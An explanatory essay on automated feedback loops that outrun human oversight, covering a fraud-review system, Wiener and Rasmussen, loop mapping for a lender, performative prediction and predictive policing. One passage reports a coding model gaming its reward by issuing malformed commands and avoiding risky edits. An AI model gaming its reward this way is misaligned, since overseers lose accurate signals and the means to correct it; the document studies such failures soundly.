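# Feedback loops in automated optimisation that outrun human oversight and correction

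## What it means for an automated system to outrun correction

Many automated systems adjust themselves based on their own results. A fraud detector learns from the cases it flagged, and a recommendation engine learns from the clicks on what it recommended. Such a system outruns correction when its behaviour moves away from what its owners or the public want faster than people can notice, understand and reverse the change. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), described this problem in 1960. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher on industrial accidents, extended the idea to companies and governments in 1997.

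### A fraud system through one full cycle

The Chinese online retailer JD.com runs a system that helps its analysts investigate suspected fraud. *SHERLOCK* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's full cycle. A suspicious case arrives as a file of order records, links between accounts and short texts such as delivery notes. A language model reads the file, looks up the company's terms and past cases in a knowledge base, and writes an analysis that ends in a verdict of malicious or benign. In one example, a cluster of accounts orders coffee through a single network address. On the first pass, the model flags a probable bot farm. On the second, it retrieves a rule about office workers sharing a connection and withdraws the flag.

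An expert then reads the analysis and accepts or corrects it. Software turns the corrections into training examples, training adjusts the model to them, and the new version is used on the next cases.

The system tracks the share of analyses that experts accept, averaged over the last seven days, and retrains without anyone having to decide when. Retraining starts whenever that share falls 5% below the level where it settled after the previous update. Over 90 days, fraudsters' new tactics lowered acceptance twice. It recovered to 86% after the first round of retraining and 87% after the second.

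### The parts of the cycle

A *feedback loop* is a chain in which a system's outputs change the data or conditions that shape its later outputs. At JD.com, the model's analysis prompts the expert's response, which produces a training example that shapes the next analysis. *A system dynamics glossary* (Ford, 2019) defines two kinds of feedback loop by their effect. In a *balancing loop*, a deviation sets off a change that reduces it, as when a thermostat cuts the heating in a warm room. The retraining trigger creates a balancing loop because falling acceptance leads to training that raises acceptance. In a *reinforcing loop*, a deviation leads to a larger deviation in the same direction. Engineers also call this positive feedback, where "positive" does not mean beneficial.

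One cycle can contain both kinds. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) repeats a standing warning in software engineering that systems which influence their own future training data can amplify their biases. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how this might happen through human reviewers. A tired reviewer approves a plan because it reads fluently. If training treats the approval as success, later versions of the system produce smoother, simpler summaries, which reviewers scrutinise even less. This mechanism is possible but has not been measured, and Lu and colleagues report no sign of it at JD.com.

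The conditions for it exist there. Average review time fell from 15.24 minutes a case under the older system to 3.13 minutes, while daily throughput rose from 945 cases to 4,600. Total review time therefore stayed at about 240 hours a day, spread over nearly five times as many cases. Much of the time saved per case may be sound, because the model gathers evidence that analysts used to gather by hand, but hasty approvals raise the acceptance rate as much as careful ones do.

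Acceptance is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of what its owners want. JD.com wants to catch fraud and leave honest customers alone, and its own figures suggest that acceptance can be a poor measure of this. On 1,000 cases labelled by experts, the older system wrongly flagged 4% of the benign ones, against 10% for the better version of SHERLOCK. It also scored slightly higher on F1, which combines false alarms with missed fraud (0.88 against 0.86). In live use, however, experts accepted 31% of the older system's analyses and 82% of SHERLOCK's. The older system explained its verdicts with templates, so acceptance probably reflects the quality of the explanation as well as the correctness of the verdict. The results for the 90 days include only acceptance rates.

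The *loop period* is the time between one automated adjustment and the next, such as a day for a model that retrains daily. At JD.com it varies, because the trigger sets it. Some designers let a learning algorithm choose the timing. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) treats each decision to retrain as a trade-off between accuracy and operating cost, and in its tests the algorithm did better than a fixed schedule that retrained equally often.

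*Correction time* runs from the start of a harmful change to its reversal and includes detection, diagnosis, decision and action. People tend to count only the action. Suppose acceptance at JD.com dropped overnight by 10%. With the same number of cases each day, the seven-day average would take three and a half days to fall by 5% and trigger retraining. The actual recovery took about seven days, but a seven-day average takes that long to reflect even an instant improvement in full, so averaging may account for part of the gradual rise. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) puts the usual lag between detecting a degraded model and deploying a repaired one at hours to weeks. The firm has to keep operating during that lag, which does not include the time before detection.

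*Drift* is a gradual movement of a system's behaviour away from its intended purpose, through steps that each look acceptable. Machine-learning engineers use the word differently in "concept drift", which *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) defines as a change in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, such as when fraudsters adopt a new trick. A system can retrain to keep up with concept drift and still drift from its purpose. This could happen with the JD.com trigger, because it compares acceptance with the level after the last update, not with a fixed standard. Acceptance rose after both of JD.com's updates, but if it instead settled 2% lower after each update, the baseline would fall too, and ten updates would leave acceptance 18% lower.

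### A wrong objective, a growing error and a late correction

People who complain that an automated system is "out of control" may mean that its objective is wrong, that a feedback loop amplifies its errors, or that correction comes late. Each fault can occur without the others and is often tolerable on its own. An owner who checks every batch of output will soon spot a badly chosen objective. A reinforcing loop does little damage if someone halts it after two rounds. Slow correction does little harm in a system that seldom errs and never compounds its errors.

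Late correction deserves separate study when it occurs together with a wrong objective and a reinforcing loop. The wrong objective sets the direction of the error, and the loop makes it grow. How far the error goes then depends on how long people take to reverse it.

Delay also leads people to overcorrect. Sterman (2002), in *System Dynamics*, explains that people keep intervening after they have done enough because the effect of their earlier action has not yet reached them. His standard demonstration is a board game about a beer supply chain, in which each player has one customer and one supplier. Players cause large swings in stock, and their costs average ten times the optimum. They often ignore delays even when they know about them. An overseer who retunes a model every morning using last week's figures is in much the same position.

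### Wiener and the bottle factory

Wiener gave the classic statement of the argument about timing in a lecture in December 1959. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) set out to refute the common reassurance that only what people put into a machine can come out of it, so they can interfere with it whenever they like. His counterexample was a checkers program that adjusted its own strategy using the record of past games. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer.

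Wiener granted that people might in principle eventually understand any machine they build. But a machine may finish its task long before anyone understands what it was doing, and by then criticism is too late to change the outcome. Because people act slowly, he wrote, "our effective control of our machines may be nullified", and he compared this to a driver who reacts only once the car has hit the wall.

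An off switch is not enough, because someone has to know when to use it. Wiener compared the problem to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles are sound but send back no information about their position, so the patient cannot stand. He also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner may go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Nothing in the factory has broken, and the owner could have halted it on any day of those six months. Wiener concluded that anyone who starts a machine too fast to interrupt should be quite sure that its purpose is the one they really want.

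Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who wrote the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History, *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are those of its programmer or follow from them by rules that the programmer laid down. In comments he drafted two decades later, Samuel (1981) still called Wiener's concern an "almost paranoid obsession" and his fears largely unjustified.

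Samuel may well be right about where a machine's purposes come from, but his point does not answer Wiener's bottle factory example. The factory has no will of its own and follows its programmer's instruction exactly, yet it still ruins its owner because the instruction is flawed and the owner is too slow to correct it.

It also lacks a reinforcing loop. Bottles pile up at a steady rate, so an owner who learns the truth after three months instead of six halves the loss. If an error doubles every month, the same three-month delay makes it eight times as large, so correcting it late is much more serious.

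### Rasmussen and the pull towards the limit

Wiener's factory has one owner with one switch, but in most organisations correction depends on many people at different levels. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, pictured the control of a hazard as a ladder, with legislators at the top, then regulators, company management and staff, and the hazardous process at the bottom. Management structures change much more slowly than the technology at the bottom, and laws change more slowly still. Rasmussen noted that regulators typically took six to ten years to write detailed safety rules. Rules set from above can work in a stable industry, but where the process keeps changing, they describe conditions that no longer hold.

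Rasmussen also explained why the bottom of the ladder tends to move in a dangerous direction. People have some freedom in how they do their jobs, within three limits: the firm must not go bankrupt, the workload must stay bearable, and the work must remain safe. Within these limits they try small variations, which he likened to the random motion of gas molecules. The variations do not cancel out, because management pushes away from the economic limit and workers push away from the limit of effort, so practice migrates towards the limit of safety.

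A system can move towards an accident without anyone being reckless. Before the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, for instance, several departments had each economised in ways that were sensible from their own point of view. Backup defences can hide this movement because breaching one of several has no visible effect, so the defences decay while results still look good. Wider safety margins help less than expected because people adapt and use them up.

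A self-adjusting system adds a faster source of variation to the same space. If its proxy rewards lower cost or higher throughput, it searches for cheaper or faster ways of working far more often than any workforce could, and its measurements may not include the safety limit. Rasmussen's remark that "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel" applies directly to such a system.

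Rasmussen's model is a diagram, however, and Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems*, notes that it does not specify variables, units or boundaries, so an engineer cannot use it to decide what to measure. Krasnovsky proposes a monitor that supplies these for software. In two of the recorded runs, retries made up 16.67% of all attempts to call a service, below the permitted 50%, so a status check would have passed both. The share had just fallen to 16.67% in one run and just risen to it in the other, and only a record of past movement could distinguish them. Krasnovsky set the limits by hand and has not yet tied them to actual service failures.

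Whether AI developers are migrating in this way is debated. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that a company can complete every evaluation and safety review and still drift towards failure, because organisational pressures operate through those same procedures. Its argument relies on parallels with three earlier technological disasters. This gives good reason to look for drift in a company that passes its own checks, but it cannot show that a particular company is drifting.

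### Why speed alone is no fault

In an essay on places to intervene in a system, the systems analyst Donella Meadows wrote that how much a delay matters depends on how fast the thing being controlled is changing, and that responding too quickly causes overreaction. A system with a short feedback loop therefore does not necessarily outrun correction. The short loop may even help, because a repair can travel round it as fast as an error.

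*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a loop that can deploy a new version of a coding model every five hours. Cursor, the AI coding tools company that makes the model, collects users' reactions, converts them into rewards, adjusts the model, tests it for regressions and deploys it. The model twice found a way around the reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued a malformed command, so the model began issuing malformed commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty. Engineers then counted those examples as failures. Later the model began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalised for code it did not write. Engineers changed the reward after monitoring showed the rate of edits falling.

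These cases are encouraging but limited. The company itself reported them, without saying how long either fault lasted, and its account could not include faults that nobody noticed. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users expose cheating that a simulated test would reward. This holds to the extent that users can see the harm and their reactions reflect it.

Whether a system outruns correction also depends on who is correcting it. Cursor's engineers could apparently keep up with a five-hour loop. A regulator who needs six years to write a rule would face more than 10,000 versions of the model in that time.

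Anyone who runs or has to judge such a system therefore needs to know much more than its speed. The first step is to map the loops by tracing which outputs return as data and by what route. The next is to find out whether repeated retraining in each loop settles down or makes a deviation grow. If the deviation grows, whether correction arrives in time depends on how much it grows in each loop period and how many periods pass first. Much of this depends on people, so it also matters whether reviewers can properly examine what reaches them and how long detection and repair took in past failures. Operators and assessors also need to know what will slow or stop the loop, and whether anyone can undo what it has already changed. Regulators have to ask how they can approve a system that will be different by next month. Where AI systems help to build their successors, they also have to ask who can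 still check the changes when the loop is altering the tools for checking them.

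## Finding the feedback loops in a system

To map a system's feedback loops, an operator has to know what the system decides, who or what reacts, which reactions return as data, how long each takes to return, and who could notice a change. A diagram of the software alone is not enough, because much of a loop may run through customers, rivals and other institutions.

### Mapping a lender

A hypothetical lender offers one-year personal loans online. A model estimates each applicant's chance of default from income, existing debts and a credit score from a credit bureau. The lender refuses applicants above a cut-off and charges the others an interest rate that rises with their estimated risk. It retrains the model every month.

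The map of feedback loops starts with decisions, because a prediction changes nothing until someone acts on it. This lender decides whether to lend, what rate to charge and where to advertise. Accepted applicants repay or default, while refused ones go to a rival, try again later or give up. The credit bureau updates its scores, and brokers work out which applications are approved.

To find which reactions to its decisions end up in its training data, a lender can check whether those decisions could have changed the values in each column. Repayment records come only from people it accepted, while credit scores come from everyone who applies, including people it refused last year. The data leaves out people who gave up applying.

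The delays can be much longer than the loop period. The lender retrains its model monthly, but it waits a year after making a loan before training on it. Defaults show up sooner than completed repayments, so a shorter wait would make recent borrowers look worse than they are. By the time January's loans enter the training data, the lender has retrained the model about a dozen times on the results of older decisions.

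Different people see different parts of the route. The model team watches scores, the marketing team counts applications, and collections staff talk to borrowers who have fallen behind. Nobody follows the refused applicants, and the map should record that gap too.

### What the decision alters

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts feedback loops by which part of the process a decision alters. A decision can change who enters the process, what those people are really like, what the records show about them, how their cases turn out, or which cases the model learns from. Pagan and colleagues checked the scheme against 27 papers, many about fairness, so it may omit loops that those papers did not discuss. They also simulated each type of loop on a platform that recommends one item to 1,000 users in two groups.

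The lender's most obvious loop is a *model loop*, in which the model's decisions determine its later training data. Suppose the model underestimates the risk of lending to taxi drivers. The lender makes the loans, some drivers default, and retraining corrects the estimate. But if the model overestimates the risk so much that the lender refuses every taxi driver, the lender gets no repayment records that could correct the estimate. The error can then last indefinitely, even if it doesn't grow. Predictive policing data has a similar gap, because police record more crime where they patrol.

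In the simulation, the platform learned about users only when it recommended the item to them. Its prediction error soon disappeared for the more interested group but lasted much longer for the other group. There, the error faded only because random noise occasionally pushed a member over the threshold for a recommendation. A lender that never made an exception to its cut-off would not have this source of correction.

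A *sampling loop* changes who applies. If the lender refuses most applicants from one town, other residents may stop applying, and the model then gets less data about the town. In the simulation, users who received no recommendation left, and newcomers tended to resemble the users who remained. One group shrank from 504 users to 89. Pagan and colleagues give speech recognition as an example. If it works badly for people with foreign accents, they stop using it, so the new training data come mostly from native speakers.

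In an *individual loop*, the system's decisions change the person they are about. A refused applicant might borrow from a more expensive lender, fall behind on rent and really be a worse risk a year later. In the simulation, recommendations pushed users' interests towards the extremes, although this followed from an assumption that every decision strengthened a user's existing leaning.

A *feature loop* changes the recorded information about a person, whether or not the person changes. Repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score even if their income and habits stay the same. Such a loop can be useful. In the simulation, the platform's records initially understated one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the loop corrected this error by adding accurate information from users' responses. Similarly, a loan can let someone with no credit history show that they repay, but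 only if the lender accepts them.

In an *outcome loop*, a deployed model's predictions change the outcomes they predict, which is called a *performative effect*. Suppose 8% of a group would default at the standard interest rate, but the model predicts 10%. The lender charges them more, the higher payments push defaults to 11%, and the retrained model predicts 11%. The original model was too pessimistic about defaults at the standard rate, and the higher rate caused 3 of the 11 percentage points, but an analyst comparing 10% with 11% would conclude that the model was slightly too optimistic.

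Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, call this pattern self-fulfilling and contrast it with self-negating loops, in which the response to a prediction prevents the predicted outcome. A hospital that gives extra care to patients at high risk of readmission may keep them from returning. If the lender helped high-risk borrowers reschedule payments, fewer would default. The retrained model might then rate them as low-risk, and the lender might withdraw the help that had been preventing defaults.

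Pagan and colleagues call a loop *adversarial* when people adapt strategically to improve their chances, whether or not they mean harm. An applicant who opens several credit lines to raise a credit score is no more likely to repay a loan, while one who pays off debts becomes a better risk. The lender may struggle to tell them apart until the loans fall due. People can also coordinate to change the data a model learns from.

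The table gives plausible signs and delays for this lender.

| Loop | Sign | Delay before later decisions change | Who could notice first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, risk underestimated | Balancing | About 12 months | Collections staff |
| Model, risk overestimated | None, because no correcting data return | No return | Nobody, unless the lender accepts some of these applicants |
| Sampling | Reinforcing | 1–3 months for applications, 12 more for repayment data | Marketing team |
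| Individual | Reinforcing | Months or years, until the person applies again | Debt advisers or other lenders |
| Feature | Reinforcing or balancing | 1–2 months, through the credit score | Credit bureau |
| Outcome, through higher rates | Reinforcing | About 12 months | Collections staff |
| Adversarial, through altered records | Balancing if retraining discounts the altered feature | Weeks for applications, about 12 months for retraining | Staff who check applications |

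These signs are hypotheses for the lender to test. Several loops can act on the same applicants at once, so the lender cannot tell from a rise in defaults alone which loop caused it. Pagan and colleagues also warn against judging stability from the sign alone, because a reinforcing loop can level off and a balancing loop can oscillate.

### Loops between separate systems

Some loops pass through systems that the lender does not own or know about. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and other Google engineers, distinguishes direct loops from hidden ones. In a direct loop, a model influences the selection of its own training data. In a hidden loop, two systems influence each other indirectly through the world. For example, one system might choose the products on a web page and another the reviews beside them. Changing either system affects what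 users click, and therefore what the other learns. The systems can belong to competing companies, such as two investment firms whose trading models react to the same market.

Suppose the lender wrongly starts refusing self-employed people, who then apply to a rival. Each application is recorded on their credit files, which raises the risk score the rival's model gives them. The rival refuses many of them too, and they return to the first lender with worse files. Self-employed applicants appear to both companies to be getting riskier, and the companies may attribute this to the economy. Either could audit its own model without finding the loop, because half of the loop runs through the other company. Pricing algorithms that react to one another can create the same problem.

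Hidden loops can also form inside one company. Sculley and colleagues call systems *undeclared consumers* if they use a model's output without the knowledge of the team that runs the model. The lender's marketing team might copy risk scores from a log and stop advertising in districts where the average score is high. Fewer people there would apply, and the model team would see demand change without knowing that its scores had caused it. An operator can look for such uses by checking which accounts read the scores, and can discourage new ones by restricting access.

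The problem persists. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) still lists both undeclared consumers and hidden loops, and links the former to teams that reuse AI components without registering them. Newer systems also have more parts that can affect one another. *Mining the Self-Rewriting System* (2026) describes a loop in which a drift alarm triggers a release check, the release changes what AI agents can look up, and the agents' logs then feed the next drift alarm. It treats all the parts as a single state, *s*, which changes according to

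*s*<sub>t+1</sub> = *F*(*s*<sub>t</sub>, *a*<sub>t</sub>),

where the actions *a* also depend on *s*. A separate map for each model would miss this loop, even if every map were correct.

### Reward reports as a living record

A map of feedback loops goes out of date when the system or its users change. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) proposes that designers keep a *reward report*, a document they revise throughout a system's life. The reward is the quantity that a learning system is trained to maximise. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) sets out six sections for the report: basic details, the purpose of the optimisation, the people and institutions involved, the implementation, the evaluation and the plans for maintenance.

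Several of its questions are directly relevant to feedback loops. Designers state how they collect data for retraining, why they retrain as often as they do and whether the sources have changed. They also state which effects of the system they included in the optimisation and which they left out. In the maintenance section, they set a date for the next review, name events that would bring it forward and include a changelog that records each update and the reason for it. Gilbert and colleagues regard the changelog as the main difference from other documentation such as model cards, which summarise a model's intended use and test results.

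Before lowering its cut-off for acceptable risk, for example, the lender could write that it expects applications from first-time borrowers to fall by no more than 5% over six months. It could also name a manager who must reopen the report if they fall by more than that. The estimate might be wrong, but the manager would have a reason to investigate a decline that might otherwise be mistaken for ordinary variation.

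No organisation is publicly known to keep reward reports routinely. Gilbert and colleagues wrote the published examples themselves, including one for Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 with help from Meta's team. The project's website, Reward Reports, offers a template but lists no adopters. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites reward reports as a notable proposal for documentation, but *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) calls the wider task of keeping such records current "an open and pressing problem". Even model cards, which require less information, are "static in practice" according to *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025). Because reward reports have no known regular users, there is little evidence on whether they help anyone catch a harmful loop sooner.

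### Mistakes in reading the map

People often mistake drift that the system caused for a change in the outside world. In *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) point out that a software fault, a change in customers' behaviour and the system's own actions can all produce similar shifts in data. They propose asking which team's part of the system the shift came from, then which component caused it, and finally whether outside events explain it. They have outlined this method but not yet evaluated it. If the lender traces a shift to a change in applicants' behaviour, it should keep looking, because its own decisions may have caused that change.

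The cause is often mixed. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, describe the data at time *t* as

*D*<sub>t</sub>(θ) = (1 − α<sub>t</sub>) *D*(θ) + α<sub>t</sub> *P*<sub>t</sub>.

Here θ is the deployed model, *D*(θ) is the distribution of data that its use produces, and *P*<sub>t</sub> is a distribution that the model does not affect. The weight on *P*<sub>t</sub> is α<sub>t</sub>, which lies between 0 and 1. A team that attributes every change in its data to the economy is in effect assuming that α<sub>t</sub> is 1.

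To separate the causes, the lender needs some cases that the model did not influence. Sculley and colleagues suggest adding some randomness to decisions or shielding part of the data from the model's influence. Suppose the lender raises interest rates just before a recession but keeps the old rates for a random sample of borrowers. Defaults rise from 5% to 7% among borrowers charged the higher rates, and to 6% in the sample. If the sample is large enough to be reliable, the higher rates account for about one percentage point of the rise. The other point may come from the recession, but it could also include the lender's effect on who applies, which would affect both groups.

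The other mistake is to log results without the decisions that shaped them. Suppose 10,000 people apply for loans in one year, the lender accepts 4,000, and 3,800 of them (95%) repay. The next year it applies a stricter cut-off to 10,000 similar applicants, accepts 3,000, and 2,910 (97%) repay. A log of loans alone shows a higher repayment rate, but not that the lender refused 1,000 more people, about 890 of whom would probably have repaid.

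The lender should therefore keep a record of every applicant, including those it refused. Each record should include the information available at the time, the model version, the score, the cut-off, the rate offered, any changes staff made, and whether the lender made the decision at random. It may be impossible to reconstruct this later if the credit bureau has updated the scores or the lender has discarded the old model.

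## Testing whether retraining settles or runs away

In the lending example, predicting a default rate of 10% instead of 8% led to higher interest rates, which pushed defaults to 11%. If each extra point predicted keeps adding 1.5 points of defaults, and each new model is trained on loans made under the previous one, the loop runs away, with predictions rising from 10% to 11%, 12.5%, 14.75% and about 18%. If each extra point predicted adds only half a point of defaults, the predictions fall from 10% to 9%, 8.5% and 8.25%, and the error dies out without anyone correcting it.

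A loop's *growth factor* is the number that multiplies an uncorrected deviation in each loop period. It is 1.5 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Operators rarely know it in advance, but certain conditions keep it below 1, and operators can estimate it roughly from a record of past models.

### The stable point

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) studies an idealised form of retraining. An institution deploys a model, people respond to its predictions, and the institution fits a new model to the resulting data, then repeats the process. A *stable point* is a model that this procedure leaves unchanged because it is already the best fit to the data its own use produces.

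Some loops have no stable point. Suppose an outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than one half, and 0 otherwise. With each retraining, the model's prediction then alternates between 1 and 0 forever. A route planner that sends every driver away from the road it expects to be jammed would behave similarly.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining reaches a single stable point if

ε < γ / β.

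Here ε is the sensitivity of the data, which is how far the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. The loss is the measure of error that training minimises, and its curvature γ is how sharply it rises as the model moves away from the best fit. The smoothness constant β limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data or the model changes.

To see why this works, suppose two lenders have slightly different models. Their borrowers respond a little differently, so the new data differ by at most ε times the difference between the models. Each lender then retrains by finding the lowest point of its loss, which is shaped like a bowl. If the bowl is steep, a small change in the data barely moves the lowest point, but if it is shallow, the lowest point can move a long way. The new models therefore differ by at most εβ/γ times as much as the old ones did. When εβ/γ is below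 1, every round brings the two models closer together, and the lenders end up with the same model wherever they started. The same argument applies to successive models at one lender, so each retraining changes the model less than the last.

Perdomo and colleagues showed that the limit is tight by constructing loops that never settle once ε reaches γ/β, but a loop that breaks the condition may still settle. They simulated a lender using 18,357 records from a public credit dataset, with applicants who adjusted three features, such as their number of open credit lines, to look less risky. Full retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants could adjust only a little, and diverged when they could adjust a lot. A method that moved the model by one small step each round also settled at low sensitivities, although none of the sensitivities tested met the theoretical condition for that method.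 An operator should therefore treat a failed condition as a warning and measure what the loop does.

### A recursion with numbers

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analysed a simpler case that an operator can work through by hand. A video platform predicts how many minutes a visitor will watch each video. It displays videos with high predictions more prominently, so a higher prediction leads to more watching. Hardt assumes that the average watch time is

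*a* × true signal + *b* × current prediction.

The true signal is the part that doesn't depend on the model, such as the quality of the video. The number *b* is the strength of the performative effect.

The platform chooses its next prediction *q* to minimise the average of (*q* − *y*)² + *dq*², where *y* is the observed watch time. The second term is a *regularisation* penalty, which favours small predictions. If the average of *y* is *m*, the best *q* is the one at which the slope, 2(*q* − *m*) + 2*dq*, equals zero. This gives *q* = *m* / (1 + *d*), and so

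next model = (*a* × true signal + *b* × current model) / (1 + *d*).

Setting the next model equal to the current one gives the stable point, *a* × true signal / (1 + *d* − *b*). Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from that point by the growth factor, *b* / (1 + *d*). The loop settles when the absolute value of *b* is below 1 + *d*. The penalty steadies the loop by adding curvature to the loss.

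The table starts with a prediction of 1 for a video whose true signal is also 1, and sets *a* = 1.

| *b* | *d* | Growth factor | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 20 rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.80 | 3.69 | 4.95 | Settles at 5 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 2.20 | 9.93 | 225 | Runs away |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.47 | 2.57 | 3.31 | Settles at 3.33 |
| −1.2 | 0 | −1.2 | −0.20 | −0.90 | 21.4 | Swings more and more widely |

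The last row is a balancing loop that overreacts. (Negative minutes make no sense, but the same arithmetic applies to quantities that can fall below zero.)

### Settled does not mean accurate

In the first row, the platform ends up predicting 5 minutes of viewing for a video that people would watch for 1 minute based on quality alone. Visitors do watch it for 5 minutes, so anyone who checks predictions against outcomes will find no error. But 4 of those minutes come from the platform's promotion of the video.

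In the third row, the penalty stops the runaway, but the model settles on a prediction of 3.33 minutes while visitors watch for 1 + 1.2 × 3.33 = 5 minutes. Every prediction is then a third too low, and further retraining will not fix it.

According to Hardt, retraining preserves the ranking of items but not the absolute numbers. If *b* is the same for every video, the settled predictions are all the same multiple of the true signal, so the better video still comes first. In one of Hardt's examples, a click depends 90% on where the platform displays an item and 10% on the item's quality. Retraining still settles on quality eventually, but slowly. With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.9, each round removes a tenth of the remaining error, so removing nine tenths of the original error takes 22 rounds, or nearly two years for a model that retrains monthly.

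The ranking can also fail if some items respond more strongly to promotion than others, which Hardt's equations allow. For example, without a penalty, a video with a true signal of 1 and *b* = 0.8 settles at 5, while a video with a true signal of 2 and *b* = 0.5 settles at 4. The platform therefore permanently ranks the worse video higher.

### Estimating *b* from three models

An operator can calculate the growth factor from three successive models, before the loop settles. Subtracting one round of the recursion from the next shows that each change in the model equals the previous change multiplied by the growth factor, *b* / (1 + *d*). In the first row of the table, the predictions begin 1, 1.8 and 2.44, so the changes are 0.8 and 0.64, and their ratio is 0.8. Since *d* is 0, *b* is also 0.8. After two rounds of retraining, the operator can therefore calculate that the signal is 1.8 − 0.8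 × 1 = 1 and the stable point is 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5.

With many videos, the operator has all three models score the same fixed set. To get one estimate for the whole set, the operator multiplies each video's second change in score by its first, adds up the results, and divides by the sum of the squared first changes.

This estimate is sensitive to noise. Suppose that limited training data shift the second and third models by up to 0.1 each. The error in the second model feeds into the third, and the ratio can fall anywhere between 0.58 and 1.09, so an operator could mistake a loop that settles for one that runs away. Averaging over many videos helps while the model is still moving. Once it has settled, the remaining changes are only noise. If that noise is independent from round to round, the averaged ratio in this example tends towards −0.1, even though the real growth factor is still 0.8.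 The best time to measure is soon after a substantial change to the model, while the resulting adjustments are large.

A changing environment can mislead the operator even with unlimited data. If the true signal rises from 1 to 1.3 before the third model, perhaps because of a holiday, the predictions are 1, 1.8 and 2.74. The ratio is then 1.18, so a harmless loop seems to be running away. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If *b* = 1.2 and the signal falls from 1 to 0.7, the ratio is 0.95, so a runaway loop seems to be settling. Hardt shows that when the environment changes like this, the ratio no longer isolates *b* unless the operator knows something about how the signal and the response are changing. The operator can learn this from cases shielded from the model's influence. In the first example, if the signal rose by 0.3 in those cases, the operator can subtract 0.3 from the second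 change and recover the correct ratio of 0.8.

The models also have to be far enough apart for each to have been trained on the results of the one before. The lender waits a year for repayment data, so its January, February and March models were all trained on loans made before any of the three existed, and it has to compare models about a year apart. If a deviation grows by half over that year, the growth factor averages only about 1.03 per month, which is easy to overlook in any single month.

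### Police patrols that produce their own evidence

The best-known demonstration of a runaway loop concerns software that uses crime records to decide where police should patrol. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this software with an urn, in which red balls stand for area A and black balls for area B. Each day, someone draws a ball, puts it back and sends the only officer to the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime, someone adds another ball of the same colour.

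Suppose first that the two areas have the same crime rate. The share of red balls settles at a random value whose probabilities depend only on the numbers of balls at the start, so no one can learn from the records that the rates are equal. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely.

If A has a crime rate of 10% and B has a rate of 11%, B should get about 52% of patrols. But in the long run, the urn model sends every patrol to B. The officer finds slightly more crime per visit there, which leads to more visits, and each visit is another chance to add a ball for B.

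This runaway can be extremely slow. On average, the number of B balls has to grow about 2,000-fold before the ratio of A balls to B balls falls by half. The runaway is faster if the urn discards old records, because recent patrols then make up more of the evidence.

Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn model with data from Oakland, California, using the two areas with the most recorded drug incidents. Based on estimates of drug use, the busier area should have received 56.7% of patrols. They simulated 1,000 days, with each ball having a 1% chance of disappearing each day, and the area's share moved towards 100%. Adding crimes reported by residents, with equal weight, reduced the error but did not remove it.

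Their remedy is to discard discovered crimes in proportion to how often police visit. If 90% of patrols go to A, the analyst drops 90% of the crimes discovered in A and 10% of those discovered in B. With equal crime rates, A then adds records at a rate proportional to 0.9 × 0.1 and B at a rate proportional to 0.1 × 0.9, so the extra patrols no longer give A more records. Weighting each record in inverse proportion to the number of patrols has the same effect. In the Oakland simulation, the corrected urn moved towards the right shares.

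The correction works on the data, so a police force could apply it to commercial software without access to the code. Ensign and colleagues tested this on an implementation of PredPol, a widely used product, in 300 simulated year-long runs. Patrol allocations varied wildly between runs without the correction. When the correction was applied, they stayed around the correct shares but were still noisy.

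These results rest on the generous assumption that officers discover crime, and residents report it, at rates that match the true rate in each area. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that real reporting is skewed and that their correction might then fail. The urn model also leaves out deterrence. If patrols prevent crime, part of the loop is balancing, and the records might shift away from the most heavily patrolled area. The study proves that this kind of updating can run away even when the crime data are otherwise accurate, but it does not measure how far any real police force has drifted.

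### Hospital models that erase their own warnings

In hospitals, retraining can make a model less useful because doctors acted successfully on its predictions. Suppose that 30% of patients with certain symptoms would die under ordinary care. A model predicts this, doctors give those patients extra treatment, and only 15% die. The retrained model predicts 15%, so doctors give less extra treatment and 22.5% die. If treatment keeps responding in this way (*b* = −0.5), the prediction settles at 20%. That is the correct death rate under the care that results from the prediction, but a doctor deciding whether to treat needs to know that the rate would be 30% without extra care.

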